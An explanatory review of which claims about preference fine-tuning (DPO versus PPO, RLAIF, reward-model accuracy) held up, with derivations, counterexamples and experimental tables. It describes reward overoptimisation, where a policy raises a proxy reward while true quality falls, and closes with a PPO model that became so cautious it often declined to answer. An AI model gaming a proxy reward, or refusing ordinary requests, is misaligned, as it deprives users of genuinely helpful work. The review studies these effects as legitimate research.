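# Which empirical claims about preference fine-tuning held up and which were later reversed

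## How preference fine-tuning works and how claims about it are tested

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage of language model training that uses comparisons of answers. For each of many prompts, a person or another AI system judges which of two answers is better, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred ones. Before this stage, the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and has usually gone through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says the comparisons mostly add style, broadly defined to include tone, format and preferences too subtle to write down as rules. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took its standard form with OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and became famous with ChatGPT.

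Much of what practitioners believe about preference fine-tuning comes from a few papers published between 2022 and 2024. One reported that a simple algorithm does as well as a complicated one, and another reported that labels from an AI system do as well as labels from people. Other researchers have since repeated such comparisons with different models, settings and judges. Understanding their results requires some knowledge of how the training works and what researchers measure.

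### From one comparison to a changed model

A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. For example, a labeller might compare two answers to the prompt "Why does bread rise?" Answer A is that yeast feeds on sugar in the dough and gives off carbon dioxide, which the dough traps as bubbles. Answer B is that bread rises because the oven is hot. If the labeller picks A, then A is the chosen answer and B is the rejected one. The pair contains no score for how good A is or how much better it is than B.

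To learn from such data, researchers need an assumption about how hidden quality turns into visible choices. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(z), \qquad z = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and the left side is the probability that a judge prefers the first to the second. The reward $r(x,y)$ is a number that measures how good $y$ is as an answer to $x$. The logistic function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If answer A has a reward of 1.5 and answer B has 0.5, the gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so judges would pick A about 73% of the time. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change this probability, so a reward score means little except in comparison with another score from the same source.

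In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model to the pairs. They take a copy of the language model, give it a final layer that outputs a single number, and train it to lower this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ denotes the reward model's adjustable weights, $\mathcal{D}$ the set of preference pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over them, and $y_c$ and $y_r$ the chosen and rejected answers. With the scores above, the bread pair contributes a loss of 0.31. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31.

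Next comes the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and treats as a probability distribution over answers. RLHF looks for the policy that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\, y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The policy is $\pi_\theta$, with adjustable weights $\theta$, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that it generates $y$ in response to $x$. The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a fixed copy of the policy from before this stage. The KL divergence measures this drift as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the two models are identical. The number $\beta$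 sets the weight of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answers on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

The policy produces its answers by sampling discrete words, so this objective can't be differentiated directly, and early RLHF used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO). In each round of PPO, the policy writes new answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. Another network, the value function, predicts at each token (a word or piece of a word) how much reward is still to come. PPO makes tokens more likely if they led to more reward than predicted and less likely if they led to less. It also clips the updates, so that once a token's probability has moved by a set fraction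 in the desired direction, that token gets no further push in that round. A typical run therefore involves the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value function, each of which has settings or training choices that can go wrong.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed a shorter route from the bread pair to a changed model, direct preference optimisation (DPO). Because the best solution of the RLHF objective ties an answer's reward to how far its probability has risen above the reference model's, they could put the policy into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the reward model:

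$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h_\theta(y_c) - h_\theta(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad h_\theta(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This is the loss on one pair, and developers minimise its average over all the pairs in $\mathcal{D}$. The new symbol, $h_\theta(y)$, is the logarithm of the factor by which training has raised the probability of answer $y$. There is no separate reward model, and the policy generates no answers during training. Developers only need the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the answers already in $\mathcal{D}$. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so the fraction is 1 for both answers and the loss on the bread pair is 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B. The loss falls only to 0.63. To express the 73% preference from earlier,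 the policy would have to raise the probability of A relative to that of B by a factor of about 22,000. Modest shifts at a few dozen tokens are enough to do this, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

Only the difference between the two logarithms enters the loss. Training can therefore lower the loss even while the chosen answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster, which Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, illustrates with a run on a model of one billion parameters. Oddities like this prompted a long list of variants. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed one of the best known:

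$$\ell_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,a_\theta(y_c) - a_\theta(y_r)\,] - \gamma\big), \qquad a_\theta(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

This loss doesn't use a reference model. Dividing by the answer's length in tokens, $|y|$, removes an incentive to inflate the probabilities of long answers, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the chosen answer's score has to exceed the rejected answer's. Meng and colleagues compared this loss with DPO and seven other methods.

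### Where the answers come from

PPO is an online method, which means it learns from answers generated by the current policy, and these change as the policy changes. DPO in its original form is offline and learns from a fixed dataset. In their summarisation experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used human comparisons of summaries written by a different but similarly trained model.

The loss does not determine whether training is online or offline. Developers can run DPO online by sampling new answers during training and labelling them as they go. Some setups fall in between. In half of their main settings, Meng and colleagues had the starting model write five answers to each prompt, scored them with a small ranking model, and used the best and worst as the preference pair, but they did this only once. Comparisons between DPO and PPO therefore often vary both the algorithm and the freshness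 of the data, so a gap in results need not come from the algorithm.

In best-of-n, the model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, and the user sees only the one that the reward model scores highest. The policy needs no training. Generating $n$ answers for every query takes a lot of compute, but researchers like the method for experiments because it lets them test a reward model without the complications of reinforcement learning. They can also calculate the KL divergence from the starting model with an exact formula, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives about 5.9 for the best of 1,000.

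Both PPO and best-of-n raise a score that only approximates what people want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens when a policy optimises such a score too far, using one large reward model in place of a human. They treated its score, the gold reward, as the truth. They trained another reward model on the large one's labels and optimised the policy for that model's score, the proxy reward. As optimisation went on, the gold reward first rose and then fell, and they fitted the curve with a simple formula. Overoptimisation is the part of the curve where a higher proxy reward brings a lower gold reward.

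### How researchers measure the result

The most direct way to test a training method is to train a model with it and have people compare its answers with another model's. The result is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judges prefer one model's answer. A win rate of 50% means that neither model is ahead. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) tested AI labels this way. In RLAIF, a language model makes the comparisons that people make in RLHF, and the rest of the training stays the same. Human evaluators ranked the competing models' answers to each prompt, with no ties allowed.

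A model's win rate depends on what it is compared with. Rafailov and colleagues compared their models' summaries with summaries written by people, whereas AlpacaEval 2, a widely used set of 805 questions, compares each model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. A model that wins 60% of the time in the first comparison could be no better than one that wins 20% of the time in the second. Sample size also limits how precise a win rate is. If each of 805 questions is scored simply as a win or a loss, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points either way.

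Human judges are slow and costly, so most studies use an AI judge. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) describe judges that compare two answers, grade a single answer on a scale, or grade with a reference solution. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. But AI judges often favoured whichever answer came first. On pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and an early Claude model only 24%. They recommend asking twice with the order swapped and counting a win only if both verdicts agree.

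A bias toward long answers is harder to remove, because longer answers are often better. AlpacaEval 2 reports a second, length-controlled win rate that corrects for this bias statistically. The correction can be large. In the results that Meng and colleagues list, Claude 3 Opus wrote the shortest answers of the eight models, and the correction raises its win rate from 29.1% to 40.5%.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full training run the gold standard for judging a reward model, but prohibitively expensive. A cheaper measure is accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. Guessing would earn 50%. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) collected pairs on chat, safety and reasoning, and ranked more than 80 reward models by their accuracy on them. Many of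 the pairs have a checkable reason why one answer is better, such as a bug in the rejected code.

Using such a ranking to pick a reward model for training also assumes that a more accurate reward model will produce a better policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) calls accuracy "a natural yardstick" for how far raising the proxy reward is likely to raise the true reward. But *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) described the link between accuracy and the quality of the trained policy as under-explored, although accuracy was already the common measure.

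### Six claims and three verdicts

The table lists six influential claims as they are usually stated, along with the original evidence for each. Unlike the others, the claim about accuracy is more an assumption behind the use of a benchmark than a finding the benchmark's makers reported.

| Claim | Source | Date | Original evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality rises and then falls along a fixed curve as optimisation against a reward model goes on | Gao and colleagues | October 2022 | A reward model in the role of the human; GPT-3-type models |
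| DPO matches PPO with almost no tuning | Rafailov and colleagues | May 2023 | Film-review sentiment, summaries and dialogue; models of up to 6 billion parameters |
| AI judges favour long answers | Zheng and colleagues | June 2023 | Three AI judges; 23 answers padded with repetition |
| RLAIF is as good as RLHF | Lee and colleagues | 2023 (conference version 2024) | Summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue; Google's PaLM 2 models |
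| A more accurate reward model gives a better policy | Assumed in the use of rankings such as that of Lambert and colleagues | March 2024 | Accuracy on fixed preference pairs |
| Newer variants of DPO beat DPO | Meng and colleagues | May 2024 | Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters; mostly GPT-4 judges |

A claim counts as replicated if later studies confirmed it with other models, data or research teams. It counts as qualified if it holds only under specific conditions, such as with small models or offline data. It counts as reversed if better evidence contradicts it. A study carries more weight if it tuned both methods being compared, covered several model sizes, or checked its AI judge against human judgments, not just because it is newer. The verdict also depends on the claim's wording, since "DPO did as well as PPO on three tasks with models of up to 6 billion parameters" can still hold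 when evidence contradicts "DPO matches PPO".

### How a claim can fail

Outperforming a baseline proves little if the baseline works poorly. For their dialogue experiment, Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or sampling setting at which it did better than the untuned base model. They instead used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO. This substitution was sensible and they disclosed it, but this part of the evidence includes no working PPO model.

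Poor tuning can make either method in a comparison look worse than it is. Rafailov and colleagues did not meaningfully tune $\beta$ in their summarisation experiment, and they noted that DPO might do better than their results showed. According to Lambert's textbook, no clearly influential model used DPO until the autumn of 2023, when developers found that it needed a lower learning rate (the size of each training step). Anyone who tried it that summer with the wrong rate could have wrongly concluded that it did not work. Meng and colleagues call tuning crucial for every offline method they tested, so a well-tuned new variant can beat a poorly tuned old one even if its loss function is no better. Gao and colleagues mostly kept PPO's default settings and warned that other settings might produce different trends.

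Academic groups can rarely afford large runs, and a difference between two methods at 7 billion parameters may shrink, grow or change sign at 70 billion. Researchers can't tell which will happen from an experiment at a single model size.

A biased judge is more misleading, because its bias can favor the same changes that training produces. If a method makes answers longer and the judge favors long answers, the win rate goes up whether or not the answers have improved. When Rafailov and colleagues asked GPT-4 only which summary was better, it preferred longer and more repetitive ones than people did, so they switched to a prompt that also asked which was more concise. The change reversed the result of a head-to-head comparison with PPO, with DPO's summaries winning 47% of the time under the simple prompt and 54% under the concise one. With human judges, DPO's summaries won 58% of the time.

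Finally, a sound result can be overstated when others repeat it. Lee and colleagues tested three tasks, with a large model labelling data for a much smaller one. On a further dataset of preferences collected from Reddit, neither human nor AI labels brought a meaningful gain over SFT once they had corrected for length. They therefore write cautiously in their abstract that the results "suggest" RLAIF can perform on a par with human feedback. Lambert says in a lecture that "AI feedback works just as well," which practitioners are more likely to remember.

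## Proofs that DPO and reward-based training reach the same result

Rafailov and colleagues supported the claim that DPO matches PPO with a proof as well as experiments. They proved that, under certain conditions, the policy with the lowest DPO loss is the one RLHF would reach by fitting a reward model and then optimising against it perfectly. Later papers have mostly accepted the algebra but questioned the conditions.

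### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

Take one prompt $x$ and any reward function $r$. Writing out the KL divergence in the RLHF objective and dividing by $-\beta$ turns the search for the best policy into a minimisation:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

The reward can move inside the logarithm as a factor $e^{r/\beta}$ that multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The products, written $w(x,y)$ below, don't sum to 1 over all answers, so the next step divides them by their sum, $Z(x)$, to get proper probabilities:

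$$w(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y} w(x,y), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{w(x,y)}{Z(x)}$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the first is lowest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference model with each answer reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

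This formula is of little direct use, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every answer the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues solved it for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the term $\beta\log Z(x)$, which is the same for both answers, cancels. The probability of a choice can then be written using only the policy and the reference model. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and maximizing the likelihood of the observed choices gives the DPO loss.

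Suppose the two answers about bread are the only possible ones, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, their rewards are 1.5 and 0.5, and $\beta$ is 1. Then $Z$ is 3.07 and the best policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. To work back from the policy toward the rewards, we take the logarithms of 0.73/0.5 and 0.27/0.5, which are 0.38 and −0.62. Each is lower than the original reward by $\log Z$, which is 1.12, so they still differ by 1.

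### What the equivalence assumes

The cancellation relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which fits badly when one answer always wins. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) explains that the reward gap is then infinite, so the optimal policy gives the losing answer zero probability, whatever the value of $\beta$. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, so every preference in them looks certain.

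The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution over answers and that training finds the exact minimum. A neural network with a fixed number of weights can't represent every distribution.

Finally, the data have to cover the answers that the policy could give. In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) call the equivalence "folklore" and say it requires the policy's implied reward to be right for every prompt and every answer. Supervised learning can at best make that reward accurate on average over answers like those in the data. The formal theorem in the appendix of Rafailov and colleagues' paper has a related requirement, that the reference model give every answer a probability above zero.

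### Three answers and one comparison

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) gives a very small example in which DPO goes wrong. The example has three possible answers and a dataset of one comparison, in which $y_1$ beat $y_2$.

| | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

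If the policy gives $y_1$ probability $a$ and $y_2$ probability $b$, the DPO loss is $\log(1+(b/a)^\beta)$, which reaches its minimum whenever $b$ is zero and $a$ is not. The loss doesn't depend on the third answer, $y_3$, so a policy that minimizes it can still give $y_3$ a probability of 0.9. PPO can't produce this policy, because the RLHF optimum gives $y_3$ a multiple of its reference probability, which is zero. Xu and colleagues used the example to prove that PPO's possible solutions are a proper subset of DPO's.

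The example depends on that zero. Language models compute token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token, and therefore every answer, a nonzero probability. Suppose the reference probabilities are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01 instead. The DPO half of the example still holds, because the loss still depends only on $b/a$. Fisch and colleagues proved more generally that, for reference models without zeros, the global minima of the DPO loss include policies that put nearly all their probability on answers absent from the data. Their proof assumes that no answer appears in two pairs and that the policy has a free parameter for each answer. A larger $\beta$ can slow the drift towards such a policy but doesn't remove it as a solution.

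The PPO half no longer holds. RLHF now produces the policy that gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.9 if the reward model scores $y_3$ above $y_1$ by $6.1\beta$, which is 0.61 points when $\beta$ is 0.1. No comparison involves $y_3$, so the data can't rule out such a score. If the reward model is unrestricted and no probabilities are zero, the two methods have the same set of solutions, as Rafailov and colleagues' theorem implies.

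The two methods still differ in how they treat an answer that nobody compared. In RLHF, the reward model extrapolates a score for it, and the KL penalty applies to whatever the policy writes. In DPO, the outcome depends on where training starts and the path it takes. In a test by Xu and colleagues with small networks, eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one uncompared answer from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also scored such answers too highly, but PPO kept their probabilities low.

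### Coverage, and two meanings of "online"

Song and colleagues objected that the three-answer example allows unlimited errors in the implied reward. Their analysis assumes that the mean squared error on the reference model's answers is a small number $\varepsilon$. Let $C$ be the largest factor by which any policy's probability for an answer could exceed the reference model's. They proved that DPO falls short of the best policy by at most an amount proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For RLHF, a smaller constant can replace $C$, because it has to cover only policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference model, a limit that DPO lacks. If the reward model's scores stay between $-R$ and $R$, the divergence under RLHF can't exceed $2R/\beta$.

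To prove that DPO needs this "global coverage", Song and colleagues again used three answers, one of which the reference model never gives. With a real model $C$ is finite but can be enormous. If each token of a 50-token answer has a reference probability of 0.1, the whole answer has a probability of $10^{-50}$. $C$ is then at least $10^{50}$, which makes the bound too loose to guarantee anything. In that sense the zero in Xu and colleagues' table is a fair simplification. RLHF's guarantee can also be loose. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL divergence is capped at 20, which still allows the policy with 0.9 on $y_3$, whose divergence from the modified reference model is only 3.9.

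Song and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a KL penalty to DPO, computed on answers sampled from the current policy. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts, the penalty cut the KL divergence from 69 to 49 and raised the win rate from 44.4% to 50.5%, still below published results for PPO. Uncontrolled drift therefore seems to account for part of the gap between DPO and PPO. Song and colleagues called coverage "one explanation" of why online methods can do better. A later overview, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), drops the qualification and says the theorem "explains" PPO's advantage on data that lack diversity.

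In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analysed how coverage changes during batched online DPO, where the updated policy generates each new batch of answer pairs. If the batches are large enough, each update brings the policy closer to the target, so the next batch contains more informative comparisons. The number of comparisons needed to reduce the error to $\delta$ grows as $\log(1/\delta)$ times a coverage constant. They also proved that, in the worst case, any method that learns only from the starting model's answers needs a number of comparisons that grows at least as fast as $1/\delta^2$ times the same constant. At $\delta=0.01$, $\log(1/\delta)$ is about 4.6 and $1/\delta^2$ is 10,000.

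This large separation is between online and offline learning, not between DPO and PPO, since both learners can use the DPO loss. The online learner gets fresh labels from a judge who follows the true preferences exactly, whereas PPO usually relies on a reward model trained on the old comparisons. The proof also assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and a simple class of policies that contains the target.

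### When one of the models is too weak

Even with perfect coverage, DPO can fail if the policy can't represent what the data imply. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, the data are unlimited and the optimisation is exact. But the policy has only one parameter, and raising it makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, so DPO raises the parameter to favour the first, which makes the second, the best answer, less likely. With $\beta=10$, the best answer's probability falls from 33% to 30% and the average reward from 2 to 1.97. If most comparisons had been between the first two answers, DPO would have raised the average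 reward. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have raised it in either case.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, turned this kind of failure into a general comparison. They call a class of models misspecified if no member of it can represent the target, which is the true reward for the reward model and the best policy for the policy. With unlimited data and exact optimisation, there are four cases:

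| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the best policy** | Both methods find it | DPO does at least as well as RLHF, sometimes better |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well as DPO, sometimes better | Either can win; they tie if the two classes can express the same rewards |

Online DPO, which samples fresh answers during training, doesn't always improve on offline DPO. Shi and colleagues constructed a case with a weak policy and a good reward model in which it does no better. But when the policy and reward model are both weak and their model classes match, online DPO can beat both RLHF and offline DPO.

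It isn't clear which case describes a real system. InstructGPT used a 6-billion-parameter reward model to train a 175-billion-parameter policy, which suggests a weak reward model. But a reward model only has to judge a finished answer, while a policy must account at every token for how the rest of the answer is likely to turn out. Shi and colleagues argue that this makes the policy's target harder to learn for a model of the same size. They confirmed the two one-sided cases on a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model by freezing some layers of either the policy or the reward model to weaken it. This shows that the effects can occur in language models, but not which one dominates without frozen layers.

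They also attribute DPO's better results in the original DPO paper's film-review experiment to PPO's weak reward model. That can't be the full explanation, because DPO also beat a PPO run that received the true reward.

Shi and colleagues found that RLHF has an advantage over DPO when data is limited, even when neither model is misspecified. In their example, an answer has two tokens, and the reward of the first depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model that exploits this sparsity reaches an error of about $k\log d/n$ from $n$ comparisons. DPO can't get below about $d/n$, because its target mixes the reward with the reference model's behaviour and is no longer sparse. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, the DPO figure is about 14 times larger, ignoring constants.

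That rate requires an estimator that is impractical to compute. The practical estimator is only guaranteed an error of at most $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which in the same example is worse than DPO's rate beyond roughly 15,000 comparisons. The lower bound on DPO's error is proved only for about a million comparisons or more, so the theorem doesn't establish an advantage for any reward model that developers would train in practice. The GPT-2 experiments give some support for such an advantage. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, separate reward models did better than the rewards implied by DPO, especially when data were scarce.

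### What a proof can settle about a trained model

In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal solutions if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same reward functions, regardless of coverage or the amount of data. They then tested the equivalence. Their proof is compatible with Song and colleagues' result because Song and colleagues limit the reward model's scores but not DPO's implied reward.

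In one test, researchers trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts, matching offline and online training as closely as possible. The policy and the reward model started from the same SFT model and learned from the same comparisons. Both the offline and the online runs used the DPO loss with identical settings. In the online runs, the policy generated 25 summaries per post, and the summaries the reward model scored highest and lowest became the new preference pair. In theory, the two methods should have tied, but the online models' summaries clearly won when GPT-4o judged them.

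Swamy and colleagues then looked for the reason. The matched runs took equally many training steps, so extra steps weren't the cause, and nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped. Separate reward models predicted held-out preferences better than DPO's implied reward, though both had learned from the same data. Swamy and colleagues favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a network needs fewer examples to learn to judge. Consistent with this, reward models much smaller than the policy worked about as well in best-of-n as models of the policy's size. They present this explanation as the hypothesis they failed to refute.

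The equivalence theorem is correct about the best solutions of the two objectives, but the counterexamples show that a low DPO loss doesn't guarantee a good policy. Neither the theorem nor the counterexamples show how much the two methods' results differ after an actual training run. When every pair has one label and no answer appears twice, the DPO loss reaches its minimum only at infinite reward gaps, which no run attains. The resulting policy therefore depends on the learning rate and on when developers stop training, which the theorems don't account for. Xu and colleagues also trained models of up to 34 billion parameters and found that PPO did better than DPO in every test, but their three-answer example gave no reason to expect such a consistent result.

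## Head-to-head experiments on DPO and PPO, 2023 to 2024

Rafailov and colleagues made the first experimental comparison of DPO and PPO in 2023 and found DPO slightly ahead. Two larger comparisons in the first half of 2024 both found PPO ahead, by a wide margin on programming problems and a narrow one across a broad set of benchmarks.

### The original DPO experiments

Rafailov and colleagues concluded that "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters" (settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate), DPO performs as well as or better than existing RLHF algorithms, including those based on PPO. They based this on three tasks, and the PPO baseline was stronger in some than in others.

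In the film-review task, GPT-2 Large had to continue the opening of a review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the experiment needed no human or AI judge. The model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and comparing their classifier scores gave six preference pairs per opening. DPO reached a higher true reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO optimised the classifier's score directly.

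That last result is odd because the best solution of the RLHF objective has, by definition, the highest reward that any policy can reach at its KL divergence. PPO with the true reward optimises this same objective, so if a DPO policy lies above PPO's curve, PPO must not have reached the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues normalised the rewards and tuned PPO's settings for this task, so the result is evidence that PPO is hard to optimise, not that the highest reward it can reach is lower than DPO's.

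"Direct Preference Optimization" (2023) compared DPO and PPO on summarizing Reddit posts, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's did so 57% of the time, both at a sampling temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. At high temperatures, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the untuned model, while DPO's fell much less. On news articles, which neither model had seen in training, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%.

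Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of 272 judgments, but these covered only about 150 pairs of summaries. Most pairs were judged by two people, so the margin of error is between 6 and 8 points. In the same study, people preferred PPO's summaries to the SFT model's in only 57% of 122 judgments, with a margin of about 9 points. So it isn't certain from the human judgments alone that this PPO run improved on its starting point, although the gain was clearer in GPT-4's judgments.

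In the dialogue task, DPO applied to the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model did about as well as best-of-128, the stand-in for PPO, or better.

Rafailov and colleagues' claim that DPO needed little tuning is fair. They tried four values of $\beta$ on film reviews and used 0.1 or 0.5 elsewhere without a real search. The PPO baseline is the weaker part of the comparison, and a better one could have changed the outcome on any of the three tasks.

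### What a tuned PPO can do

In early 2024, DPO models often led academic benchmarks, while the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude used reward-based training. Xu and colleagues suspected that poor academic implementations of PPO explained the difference, and tested three changes to PPO.

One change is to normalise the advantages, the gaps between actual and predicted reward that PPO learns from, by rescaling them to a common size within each batch. Another is to train on larger batches, 512 answers by default instead of 64. The third is to update the reference model slowly as a moving average of the policy, so that the KL penalty doesn't keep a fast-improving policy close to its starting point.

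The table shows the effect on APPS, a set of programming problems at three levels of difficulty, with Code Llama 34B as the base model. The APPS scores are the percentage of problems solved by at least one of five generated programs. The last column gives the score that a reward model not used in training assigned to a 7B model's dialogue answers. In iterated DPO, the model writes new answers between rounds of training, and these become the next preference pairs.

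| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.532 |
| Iterated DPO | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 | 0.678 |
| PPO, baseline | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.706 |
| + normalised advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.716 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 0.718 |

On introductory problems, baseline PPO scored half as high as the SFT model and 16 points below iterated DPO. With all three changes, it scored 10 points above iterated DPO. Normalising the advantages accounts for most of the recovery, but Xu and colleagues added the changes cumulatively, so the table doesn't show what the later two would do alone. In dialogue the changes hardly mattered, and even baseline PPO scored above both iterated DPO and plain DPO, which reached 0.611. A poor PPO implementation therefore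 seems to distort comparisons with DPO most on hard tasks.

PPO's advantage over SFT also depended on model size. On introductory problems, PPO scored 29.4% with the 7B model, slightly below SFT's 30.0%, but it beat SFT by 2.7 points at 13B and 5.8 at 34B. A group limited to 7B models would have found no benefit from PPO. Iterated DPO scored below SFT at all three sizes.

In Xu and colleagues' dialogue experiment, PPO was probably better than DPO, but only slightly. They trained Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 judged the answers to 100 prompts, choosing PPO's on 42 and DPO's on 30, with 28 ties. It judged each pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a tie. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large among the 72 decided prompts would occur about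 one time in five. Human evaluators favored PPO 45 to 29, with 26 ties. When GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the dataset's chosen answers, the two models did almost equally well, with PPO winning 57 to 22 and DPO 55 to 24.

The gap is much larger on CodeContests, a harder set of competitive programming problems. The 34B model generated 1,000 programs for each problem. These were filtered using the public tests in the problem statement, and ten were submitted to hidden tests. PPO solved 22.4% of the problems, compared with 15.2% for SFT, 3.2% for iterated DPO and 0% for DPO. AlphaCode, an earlier DeepMind system with 41 billion parameters, solved 16.4%.

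A score of zero means that training broke the model, and Xu and colleagues report that it produced many meaningless fragments of code. They had trained it on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, not on programs it had generated. They also searched less widely for good DPO settings. They tried several batch sizes and values of $\beta$, but list only one learning rate, twice the rate used in the next comparison. Early users of DPO found that it is sensitive to the learning rate.

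The programming results are also limited as evidence about preference fine-tuning for a more basic reason. PPO's reward was 10 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise, so there was no reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit. Most preference fine-tuning has no such tests, and PPO has to use a reward model trained on the same comparisons DPO uses.

On SafeRLHF, a dataset of more than 30,000 expert comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, iterated DPO gave safe answers more often than PPO but was less helpful. With Llama 2 7B, 99.9% of iterated DPO's answers were safe, compared with 99.5% of PPO's. With the original Llama, the figures were 100% and 98.6%. On helpfulness, PPO scored 1.69 points above the dataset's official model, while iterated DPO scored 2.96 points below it.

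In an appendix, Xu and colleagues report a clearer exception to the conclusion that PPO wins in all cases. When they removed every pair whose two answers had the same safety label, plain DPO beat PPO on safety, harmfulness and helpfulness. The PPO model had become so cautious that it often declined to answer. The comparison is slightly uneven, because the DPO runs started from a model with extra training on safe answers and the PPO runs apparently did not.

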